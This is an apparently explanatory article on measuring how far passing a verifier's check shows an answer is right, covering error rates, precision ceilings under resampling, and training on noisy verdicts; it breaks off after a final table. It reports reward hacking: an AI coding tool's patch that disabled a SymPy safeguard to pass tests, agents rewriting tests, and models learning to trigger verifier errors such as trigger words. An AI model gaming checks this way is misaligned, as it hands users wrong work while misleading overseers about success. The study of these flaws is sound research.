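# Scoring How Checkable a Task Is When Its Verifier Is Imperfect or Exploitable

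## What a verifiability score measures and how a verifier can be wrong

A verifiability score is a number, or a short profile of numbers, that measures how strongly passing a verifier's check indicates that an answer is right. A verifier is any procedure that takes a candidate answer and returns a verdict or a score, such as a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or an AI model acting as judge. Verifiers make mistakes, partly because what they check is rarely quite the same as the intended task, which is what the person who set the task wants done.

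A test suite can pass an incorrect patch, as happened with a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected an ordinary point with coordinates 1 and 2, with an error about imaginary coordinates. The check used a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number, and with evaluation off, the function's result counted as "true" whatever the input. An AI coding tool called CodeStory wrote a patch that skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real bug reports, but it disabled the safeguard instead of repairing it. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran a further test that tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. SymPy correctly rejects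 the point with the developers' own fix, but creates it with CodeStory's patch.

SWE-bench applies a patch to the faulty version of the software, runs the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the bug, and counts the patch as correct if those files pass. Apparently, none of those files tested an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off, so a patch could mishandle that case and still be counted as correct.

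### What the score is for

Verifiability scores inform two decisions. One is which tasks AI developers can train on. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task because it determines how far an AI can "practice" it (reposted in Willison, 2025). By practice, he means that a system can restart the task, attempt it many times, and earn an automatic reward. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, turned a similar idea into a published index. They used language models to review 17,951 work tasks from O\*NET, a database of US occupations, exclude the physical ones, and rate the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including the method of verification. Verification averaged 5.2, lower than every other feature except the variety of a task's instances.

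The other decision is which results people can accept without redoing the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation can be safe without anyone understanding how an AI agent produced a result, provided somebody can afford to verify it. Its cautionary example is thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a single number between 0 and 1 for how well a machine can check an output's correctness, and argues that a person has to review even boilerplate when the number is low. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) separates crisp research tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree, and finds that fuzzy tasks are especially common in AI safety research.

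Which verifier mistakes are tolerable depends on how the verdicts are used. Training runs the check on many answers, so some errors average out. A person deciding whether to rely on one result has only one verdict.

### Verifier's law

The link between checking and training has a name, verifier's law, which comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. For adding two 900-digit numbers the effort is about the same either way, and for some tasks the asymmetry runs backwards: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The law then holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve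 every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions for easy verification:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: solutions to one problem can be ranked, not only passed or failed.

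The reasoning behind the list is that a neural network learns most when it can take many steps and each step carries a lot of signal. As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all the popular benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. Wei also notes that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence. Popular benchmarks therefore provide little information about tasks that are hard to check.

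Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or good test cases for a programming problem. A verifiability score therefore applies to a task paired with a particular verifier. For example, a programming problem should get a different score with three tests than with three hundred.

Speed and scalability can be measured, and the output format shows whether the reward is continuous. Low noise is harder to assess. Wei asks that verification be "as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible", but the correlation can fall short for very different reasons. A verifier may reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Its errors may be random, varying independently from check to check, or systematic, meaning that they follow from some property of the answer, so the same wrong answer can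 pass every time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, also separates the systematic errors that an AI system can learn to trigger from those it cannot, and concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. A verifier may also leave some requirements unchecked, as with SymPy's imaginary coordinates. Finally, the check itself can break down. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the practical running of AI training, points out that a fault in the computing environment can be mistaken for a wrong answer unless someone distinguishes the two.

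None of the eight features in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index measures how often a check errs or whether a system could game it. On the index's verification scale, a 10 means a fully deterministic programmatic check. The SymPy tests fit that description because they return the same verdict on CodeStory's patch every time, even though the verdict is wrong. However, the index is meant to show where training is feasible, and a system can be trained on a flawed check.

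### Counting the errors

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. In a hypothetical example, someone who knows which answers are right collects 100 right and 100 wrong answers to a task and runs two verifiers on all 200.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | count | 90 | 70 |
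| Right answers rejected (false negatives) | count | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | count | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | count | 80 | 100 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | right answers accepted ÷ all right answers | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Youden's index (J) | TPR − FPR | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision | right answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 90/110 = 0.82 | 70/70 = 1.00 |

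Youden's index, an old statistical measure, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of training on unreliable verdicts around it. The two verifiers here have the same index. They also have the same accuracy, since each gives the correct verdict on 170 of the 200 answers. Their correlations with the truth, which Wei uses to define low noise, are close, at 0.70 for the lenient verifier and 0.73 for the strict one. Yet 20 of the 110 answers that the lenient verifier accepts are wrong, and none of the strict verifier's 70 are.

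Precision is the figure that matters to somebody holding an accepted answer, and it depends on who produced the answers. If a share *p* of a solver's answers is right, then

precision = *p* × TPR ÷ (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

The table assumes a solver that is right half the time (*p* = 0.5). If the solver is right only a tenth of the time, 200 answers contain 20 right and 180 wrong. The lenient verifier accepts 18 of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones, so its precision drops to a third. With a solver that is right nine times in ten, the same verifier's precision is about 98%. A single precision figure for a task is therefore inadequate, especially on hard problems, where right answers are scarce. Precision also limits the gain from sampling until an answer passes, which is why *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls it the precision ceiling.

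The two errors also have different consequences. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs of olympiad problems and accepts a proof only if AI models approve it in all 16 judgments. A false positive ends the search on an invalid proof, while a false negative only delays the search, because the rejected proof usually stays among the candidates for improvement. In an audit of 300 proofs, lowering the threshold to 14 approvals out of 16 raised the false positive rate from about 1% to 17%, and the looser rule let in one incorrect proof for each correct proof it recovered. The strict rule did little harm in that system, but it would do much more where correct answers are rare and rejected ones are not reconsidered.

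On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, *Veritas* (2026) found that AI-written verifiers mainly err by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official verifiers more often err by accepting wrong ones.

### Tests, proof checkers and reward models

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A failed test usually means the program has a fault, though a badly written test can fail a correct program. A pass is evidence only about the inputs tested. Rad and colleagues expect tests to become less reliable as programming problems get harder, because the tests are sparser and AI models write more of them.

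A proof checker such as Lean checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows by the rules of logic. Someone must first translate the problem into a formal statement, called the specification. Gupta and Joshi stress that Lean's core certifies only that the proof establishes this statement. If the translation is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement without making a logical error.

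Learned reward models are neural networks trained, typically on human preferences between answers, to score any answer. AI judges do much the same job but follow written instructions instead of being specially trained. Both are used where no program can check the answer, such as when rating how helpful a reply is. They can have biases unrelated to quality, such as a preference for length, and some fail on inputs that would fool no person. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon.

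Gupta and Joshi find that whether a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type. Simple answer-matching programs tend to reject correct answers because they compare strings, so "0.5" doesn't match "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

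### How training on verdicts works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further using a verifier's verdicts instead of a teacher's. Rad and colleagues describe the training loop in four steps. First, the model writes several answers to the same problem. Second, the verifier scores each answer, usually 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Third, the training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Fourth, it adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

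Suppose the model writes eight answers and the verifier accepts two. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. If an accepted answer is wrong, it still gets +1.73. If a rejected answer is right, training makes the model less likely to write it again. If all eight get the same verdict, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

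No step in the training loop refers to the intended task. Over many rounds, training is in effect a search for whatever the verifier accepts, and a model may learn to earn its reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what developers can observe during such training is not, in general, enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Someone has to audit answers by other means. A verifiability score also requires such an audit, because a verifier's error rates cannot be determined from its own verdicts.

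### Soundness, coverage and exploitability

Three properties need scoring. Soundness depends on how many wrong answers the verifier accepts. Coverage is which of the task's requirements it checks. Exploitability is how often someone succeeds when trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

In the SymPy example, the missing test for imaginary coordinates is a gap in coverage that existed before any AI system tried to fix the bug. Soundness concerns the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, and that share depends on which wrong patches people or AI systems happen to write. Exploitability would be the success rate of an attacker who deliberately tries to write a bad patch that passes, given a stated amount of knowledge and effort.

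Calling a verifier sound can mean that it rejects every possible wrong answer, or only that it rejects most of those in a stated set. The choice of set can greatly change the measured error rate. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) planted errors by hand in correct runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents operate simulated everyday apps. When the edit left out requested work or changed a value, AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs. Abrich then repeated the last action of each correct run, which in one task sent a coworker the same payment request twice. The repeat demonstrably changed stored data in 15 runs, and the tests passed 6 of them because those tests did not count the new records. The false positive rate is therefore zero on the first set of wrong answers and 40% on the second. Abrich chose the edits after reading the tests'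 source code, so neither figure estimates how often agents make such mistakes. However, AppWorld's own baseline runs include 29 failed runs that issue the same payment request twice.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* makes a similar division for checks run by a program, separating whether the check executes correctly, whether its acceptance conditions represent the task, and whether the model under training can tamper with it. Exploitability includes more than tampering. An agent can exploit a verifier by rewriting the tests, or by finding a wrong answer that the unaltered tests accept.

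## False positives when the best of many answers is kept

A verifier can accept a wrong answer even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Resampling is a common way to improve an AI system's results. The system (here called the solver) keeps answering the same task until the verifier accepts an answer, and the user keeps that one. Resampling is appealing because pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right, keeps rising with N. However, drawing more answers does not make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

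### The precision ceiling

Suppose a solver gets a task right with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability *a* = TPR × *p* per attempt, and accepts a wrong one with probability FPR × (1 − *p*). The total chance of an acceptance is therefore *s* = *a* + FPR × (1 − *p*). Srinivasan Iyengar, in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for success after N attempts, which follows in three steps:

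1. The verifier rejects all N answers with probability (1 − *s*)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^N.
2. An accepted answer is right with probability *a*/*s*. This is as true of the thousandth attempt as of the first, because earlier rejections don't change the odds on a new attempt.
3. The chance of ending up with a right answer is the product, (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N).

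The result is the same if the user draws all N answers and picks at random among the accepted ones. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at *a*/*s*, which is the verifier's precision for that solver and task.

The table applies the formula to a verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, on an easy task (*p* = 0.2) and a hard one (*p* = 0.02). In the remaining cases the user gets no answer.

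| Attempts | Easy: pass@N | Easy: right answer kept | Easy: wrong answer kept | Hard: pass@N | Hard: right answer kept | Hard: wrong answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 4% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 21% |
| 10 | 89% | 77% | 16% | 18% | 14% | 36% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 17% | 33% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 100% | 83% | 17% | 87% | 28% | 72% |

With the same verifier, the ceiling is about 0.83 on the easy task and 0.28 on the hard one. After 100 attempts at the hard task, the solver has very probably written a correct answer, but the user most likely receives a wrong one.

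The ceiling can be written as the odds that an accepted answer is right, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) × TPR/FPR. This verifier multiplies the solver's odds by 19, which turns 1 to 4 into nearly 5 to 1 on the easy task, but 1 to 49 into only about 2 to 5 on the hard one. Raising the TPR to 1 would lift the hard task's ceiling by one percentage point, to 29%. Matching the easy task's 83% would require lowering the FPR from 5% to about 0.4%. On hard tasks, a verifiability score should therefore be much more sensitive to small differences in FPR than in TPR.

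Rerunning a fixed test suite on the accepted answer doesn't help catch false positives, because a wrong program that passes once will normally pass every time.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so averaging a verifier's FPR over many tasks can give the wrong ceiling. Suppose half of a set of hard tasks have perfect tests and the other half have an FPR of 10%. The average is still 5%, but the ceiling is 100% on the first half and 16% on the second, or 58% overall, instead of the 28% it would be if every task had an FPR of 5%. Real test suites seem to be similarly uneven. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests had an FPR of zero on most problems and much higher rates on some. A score for a whole benchmark should therefore report how the errors are spread across tasks.

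The formula also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. Iyengar warns that it may be biased when a solver keeps producing near-duplicates, especially with many samples.

### Does this matter for small budgets?

Few users draw thousands of answers, and with few attempts the verifier has few chances to accept a wrong one. Iyengar quantifies this by comparing the real verifier with one that has the same TPR but never accepts a wrong answer. If both judge the same N answers, their outcomes can differ only if the real verifier accepts a wrong one. The chance of that is at most N × FPR, so their success rates over N attempts differ by no more than that.

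With an FPR of 0.1% and ten attempts, false positives therefore lower the success rate by at most one percentage point. With an FPR of 5%, the bound is 25 points at five attempts and 100 points at 20, where it no longer limits the loss. The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. On the hard task above, five attempts succeed 8.3% of the time with the real verifier and 9.1% with the one that accepts no wrong answers. With 100 attempts, the success rates are 28% and 85%.

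So the objection is right about success rates, but success rates count a wrong answer the same as no answer. In the five-attempt case, the user gets a right answer 8% of the time and a wrong one 21% of the time. The precision is 28% regardless of the number of attempts. A small budget makes false positives less frequent only because it makes all acceptances less frequent. This may be fine on a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers, but it is little help to someone who intends to use whatever passes.

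False negatives also do more harm when few attempts are allowed. Iyengar examined patches that an AI agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Another AI model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. When the agent had one attempt, rejecting patches with an estimate below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small labelled sample to choose settings, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one from four attempts onwards.

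### Weaker and stronger solvers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) tested whether weaker models could match stronger ones by resampling. It used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, which have extended versions with many more tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined which answers were correct. Most models wrote at least 200 answers per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

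One HumanEval problem, for example, is to return only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer. The original tests contain only integers, so the program passed. It failed the extended tests, which include decimals.

Models that were weaker on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. If a strong model's first attempts are right more often than a weak model's passing answers, the weak model can't catch up through resampling, no matter how many attempts it gets. Several of the models were in this position relative to GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from problems with poor tests. The relationship was stronger on problems where fewer than 90% of passing programs were right (70 of 150 on HumanEval+ and 128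 of 321 on MBPP+).

Stroebl and colleagues describe this as a link between a model's accuracy and its "false positive rate", but they plot precision. We should expect some such link, since a weaker solver has lower precision even at the same TPR and FPR.

The FPR as defined here, the share of wrong answers that are accepted, instead rises with the solver's strength, as Iyengar found by reusing the HumanEval and MBPP data. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 (1 means identical rankings). The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+, and the FPR also rose with strength across three models on CodeContests. A likely explanation is that weak models' wrong programs tend to fail on ordinary inputs, while strong models' wrong programs fail only on unusual ones that the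 tests leave out.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a weak solver is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85% of the time. Suppose also that the verifier accepts every right answer, and that its FPR is 1.5% on the weak solver's answers and 31% on the strong one's. Precision is then 88% for the weak solver and 95% for the strong one. The strong solver's mistakes are about 20 times as likely to pass, but it makes so many fewer of them that its accepted answers are still more likely to be right.

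This makes it harder to give a verifier a lasting score. An FPR measured on last year's models will probably be too low for this year's, and the problem is worst on tasks the new model still often gets wrong, because a high *p* doesn't offset the higher FPR there. Auditors should therefore name the solver whose wrong answers they used and repeat the audit when the solver changes.

### How many attempts are worth making

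If wrong answers carry no penalty, the formula never gives a reason to stop early, since success on each task can only rise with N. Stroebl and colleagues added a penalty by giving each run a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 if no answer passed, and a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong answer that passed. They shuffled each model's 200 answers per HumanEval problem 1,000 times and averaged the reward for every possible limit on attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

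Although precision on each task is fixed, later attempts are worse than earlier ones because tasks differ in difficulty. The solver finishes easy tasks within a few attempts, so most of the later attempts go to hard ones, where precision is lower. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, using values they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy (*p* = 0.87) and 42% are hard (*p* = 0.13), and the verifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.25.

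With these values, an answer that passes on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being right. If the verifier rejects the first answer, the task is 83% likely to be hard, and an answer that passes on the second attempt has only a 58% chance of being right. On the third attempt, the chance falls to 42%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is *c* times the reward for a right one, another attempt is worthwhile only if a passing answer's chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). For a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, so the solver should stop after two attempts. For a penalty of 4 it is 80%, so the solver should stop after one, and for a penalty of 10 it is 91%, so the solver should not attempt the task.

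The best limit on attempts was much higher for the Code Llama and Command families than for the others, especially when the penalty for a wrong answer was low. Wrong answers increased only gradually with extra attempts for these two families, but became much more common for models such as Llama 3.1 70B. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also had no evidence about which penalty is realistic, and a bug in security software does more harm than one in a throwaway script.

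Pass@N is also easy to overestimate when problems vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Accepted answers to those 44 problems are also the most likely to be false positives.

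### Choosing a threshold

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user sets the lowest score that passes. A higher threshold lets through fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the TPR against the FPR for every threshold. It runs from the bottom-left corner, where the verifier rejects everything, to the top-right corner, where it accepts everything. A verifier that does no better than chance follows the diagonal.

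The link between solver strength and FPR depends on how the threshold is set. Iyengar used 19 learned reward models to score answers from two Llama 3.1 models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each solver so that 90% of its right answers passed, this was true under only 9 of the 19, no more than chance would produce. The larger model's answers apparently tend to score higher whether they are right or wrong, and adjusting the threshold corrects for this. The same correction can't be made with a pass/fail test suite, because it has no threshold to adjust.

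People often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Two classifiers can have the same area even though one is better at the threshold that matters (*Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, 2026). Under heavy selection, the bottom-left corner of the curve is the part that matters. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that when a user resamples until an answer clears the threshold, accuracy on a given question depends only on *p* and the ROC curve.

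The ceiling formula shows why the corner is so important. The verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by TPR/FPR, which is the slope of a straight line from the bottom-left corner to the chosen point on the curve. As the threshold rises, the point moves towards that corner and the ratio approaches the slope of the curve itself there. If that slope is *m*, accuracy under ever stricter selection approaches

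*m* × *p* ÷ (*m* × *p* + 1 − *p*).

On the hard task (*p* = 0.02), a slope of 19 gives a limit of 28%, a slope of 200 gives 80%, and a slope of 1,000 gives 95%. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the FPR reaches zero while the TPR is still positive, and the limit is 100%. Dorner and colleagues proved that keeping the highest-scoring of N answers has the same limit.

This is also why Youden's index can't replace the curve. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) found in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that when the user keeps the first accepted answer, the shortfall from the best achievable accuracy depends linearly on the index J. But their formula also contains *s*, the share of answers the verifier accepts. If nothing limits how selective the user can be, the formula reduces to precision = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*) × J ÷ *s*. The lenient and strict verifiers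 in the earlier 200-answer example have the same index but differ in precision because the lenient one accepts 55% of answers and the strict one 35%.

### Measuring the part of the curve that matters

Accuracy under light selection is a poor guide to accuracy under heavy selection. Dorner and colleagues proved that, in general, the same accuracy at small budgets can be followed by an eventual fall to zero or rise to 100% as the budget grows. Light selection depends on the top-right part of the ROC curve and heavy selection on the bottom-left, and neither part constrains the other much. If the curve is concave, meaning that it only gets flatter from left to right, more selection can't reduce accuracy, but accuracy may either stop improving or eventually reach 100%.

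They saw a milder version of this in practice. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, scored its answers. The two verifiers led to the same accuracy when the solver drew few answers per question, but to noticeably different accuracy when it drew more. A developer who compared them using only a few answers would have had no reason to prefer either.

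Measuring the large-budget results directly requires many generated answers. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied how accuracy changes with the number of answers when the user keeps the highest-scoring one. In 185 sets of scored answers, the median curve came within about three percentage points of its best by ten answers, so there is often little to gain from generating more. But a standard method needs 192,000 generated answers to establish such a curve on 100 questions, for every budget up to 64, to within about three points and with 95% confidence. Their method needed 79,133. The number is high partly because rare answers that outscore everything else can decide the result at large budgets and may not appear at all in a small sample.

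Pass/fail verifiers have a similar problem. If auditors check 300 wrong answers and the verifier rejects them all, the FPR could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With a TPR of 0.95, the ceiling on the hard task could then be as low as 66%. To show that the ceiling is at least 95%, the auditors would need to check about 3,000 wrong answers from the same solver and find no false positives.

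## False positives when a model is trained on the verdicts

Unlike resampling, training on a verifier's verdicts changes the solver, so each false positive makes a wrong answer more likely in future. According to the main theory of such training, the model should still learn, only more slowly, if the verifier does better than chance. But the theory assumes that errors are random, and most of the verifier errors described so far are not.

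### Why training can survive a bad verifier

Rad and colleagues start from the training loop described earlier, in which an answer's weight is its distance from the group's average score, in standard deviations. Let *w* be the share of the model's answers to a problem that are wrong (so *w* = 1 − *p* in the notation of the previous section). The derivation has three steps:

1. The verifier accepts a share *q* = TPR × (1 − *w*) + FPR × *w* of the answers, which equals TPR − J × *w*. The standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)).
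2. The average weight is (TPR − *q*)/σ for a right answer and (FPR − *q*)/σ for a wrong one. The gap between them is J/σ.
3. In the simplest version, one adjustable number in the model determines *w*. Training changes that number in proportion to *w*(1 − *w*) × J/σ, and the effect on *w* includes a further factor of *w*(1 − *w*).

The share of wrong answers therefore changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

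where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate". With J = 0.5, for example, they estimate that training needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

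The lenient and strict verifiers from the earlier 200-answer example both have J = 0.7. When half of the model's answers are wrong, the lenient verifier gives correct answers an average weight of +0.70 and wrong answers −0.70, while the strict one gives them +0.73 and −0.73. The two should therefore train a model at almost the same speed, even though 18% of the answers the lenient one accepts are wrong.

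The theory assumes that the model sometimes writes a right answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. It also assumes that training doesn't penalise the model for straying from its starting behaviour. Many developers add such a penalty to keep the model stable, and Rad and colleagues show that the model then settles where the penalty balances the pull of the verdicts. A lower J weakens that pull, so noise then lowers the final accuracy too, and more training won't restore it.

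They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using 10,239 Python problems. A test suite determined which programs were correct, and they then flipped its verdicts at random at fixed rates. After 1,410 training steps, they measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training |
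|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matches the theory at every setting. The experiment ended while the noisy runs were still behind, so it doesn't establish that noisy training eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues take no position on where those runs would have finished.

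Results from the two verifiers with J = 0.3 also suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The formula predicts this when the model is mostly wrong. At the untrained model's accuracy, σ is 0.44 for the verifier with only false positives and 0.19 for the one with only false negatives, and a smaller σ means faster learning. But the order of the two σ values reverses once the model is mostly right, so the finding may not hold for problems a model nearly always solves.

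### Random and persistent errors

In this experiment, every problem had the same error rates, and a wrong program's chance of passing didn't depend on what was wrong with it. With real tests, error rates vary between problems, and some mistakes are more likely to pass than others. For example, in the earlier problem about returning the positive numbers in a list, a program that also converts them to integers passes the original tests every time.

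Suppose all of a model's wrong programs for this problem make that mistake. Then the FPR on the problem is 1, so J is at most zero. If the tests accept every correct program too, all programs get the same score and the model learns nothing. If the tests also reject some correct programs, J is negative and training makes correct programs rarer.

Suppose a training set has 95 problems with perfect tests and five like this one. Averaged over problems, the FPR is 5% and J is 0.95. A verifier that accepts a random 5% of wrong answers on every problem has the same averages. The theory predicts that the model will eventually learn all 100 problems with the random errors, but with the persistent ones it will learn 95 and make no progress on the other five, however long it trains.

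J can also fall during training. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs for some problem are right, 40% are wrong but pass the tests, and 30% are wrong and fail. The FPR is 57% and J is 0.43, which looks high enough for learning. Training then removes the programs that fail, until every remaining wrong program passes and J is zero.

The next stage is less clear. Rad and colleagues also show that when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start gradually replaces the others. They apply this to competing right answers, but the mathematics is the same for a wrong answer that always passes. If the right programs in the example are all of one kind, the theory implies that the buggy 40% will eventually replace them.

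### How much random noise is tolerable

Training tolerates a good deal of random noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, the set of short Python problems from the previous section. They reversed every test result for every answer in a randomly chosen share of groups, and redrew the errors each time a problem came up.

Other researchers cite this work as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise. The revised version reports average performance losses of less than one percentage point at every tested rate up to 20%, about two points at 30%, and a substantial drop at 40%. It sets no general threshold, and its estimates are quite uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

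Training can tolerate some reversed verdicts because most groups still push the model in the right direction. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every weight, so that group pushes the model equally hard in the wrong direction. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average push is 80% − 20% = 60% as strong as with clean verdicts. J is also 0.6.

Noise seems to do more damage when it affects answers individually than when it affects whole groups. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best average test score was 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with group errors, compared with 0.900 without noise, though the figure for individual errors comes from only two runs. The effect of noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without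 noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues state that their random flips don't model persistent blind spots. They also tried a verifier whose errors were less artificial, an AI judge with 4 billion parameters that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. The trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of their errors, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

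### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. To isolate the effect of each type of error, they started with a verifier that was always correct and added one type at a time. The table gives the share of new problems each model solved after 500 training steps. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

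| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
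| Accepts wrong answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

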